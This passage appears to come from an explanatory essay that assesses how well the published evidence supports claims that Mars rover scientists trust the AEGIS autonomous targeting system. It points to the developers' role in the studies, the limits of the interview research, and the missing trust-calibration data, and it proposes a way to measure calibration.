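Most of the evidence for these judgements comes from the people who built AEGIS, often writing with members of the instrument teams that benefited from it. They published embarrassing failures, which makes their accounts more credible, but they decided what counted as a success and which results to report. In 2017, Francis and colleagues wrote that the mission's scientists had rapidly adopted AEGIS. The number of times it was run supports this, but doesn't show why the scientists used it.

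Convenience and mission policy could explain much of that use, since Perseverance's planners include AEGIS by default and running it takes them little extra work. A scientist who doesn't object to its place in the plan may trust it, may not care, or may be saving objections for something more important.

The ten interviews by Chan and colleagues come closest to an independent study of the scientists' trust, but they were about planning in general. Nine of the ten interviewees worked at JPL, as did three of the researchers, and the study was published before Perseverance had used AEGIS.

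In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021) tested mock-ups of planning tools with JPL operators and scientists, using an imaginary mission to Neptune. They proposed that a team simulate what an autonomous spacecraft might do, adjust the goals and repeat until the team is satisfied, which they expected would build trust. They judged the tools suitable, but the study wasn't about AEGIS, and Francis was one of the researchers.

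*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* points out that assessing calibration directly means comparing people's trust with independent evidence of how well the system performs. Nobody has published trust ratings for AEGIS or an independent check of its success rate. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) adds that feedback can fail to change people's beliefs, change them too little, or change them without affecting what people do. A log of AEGIS runs can't show which of these failures occurred.

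The teams could collect the missing data with little effort. Before each run, a few scientists could write down the chance that AEGIS would hit the material they wanted, and someone outside the AEGIS team could later judge what it hit. If the scientists estimated a 90% chance at sandy stops and AEGIS succeeded 60% of the time, they would be overestimating it there, though running it could still be the right decision.
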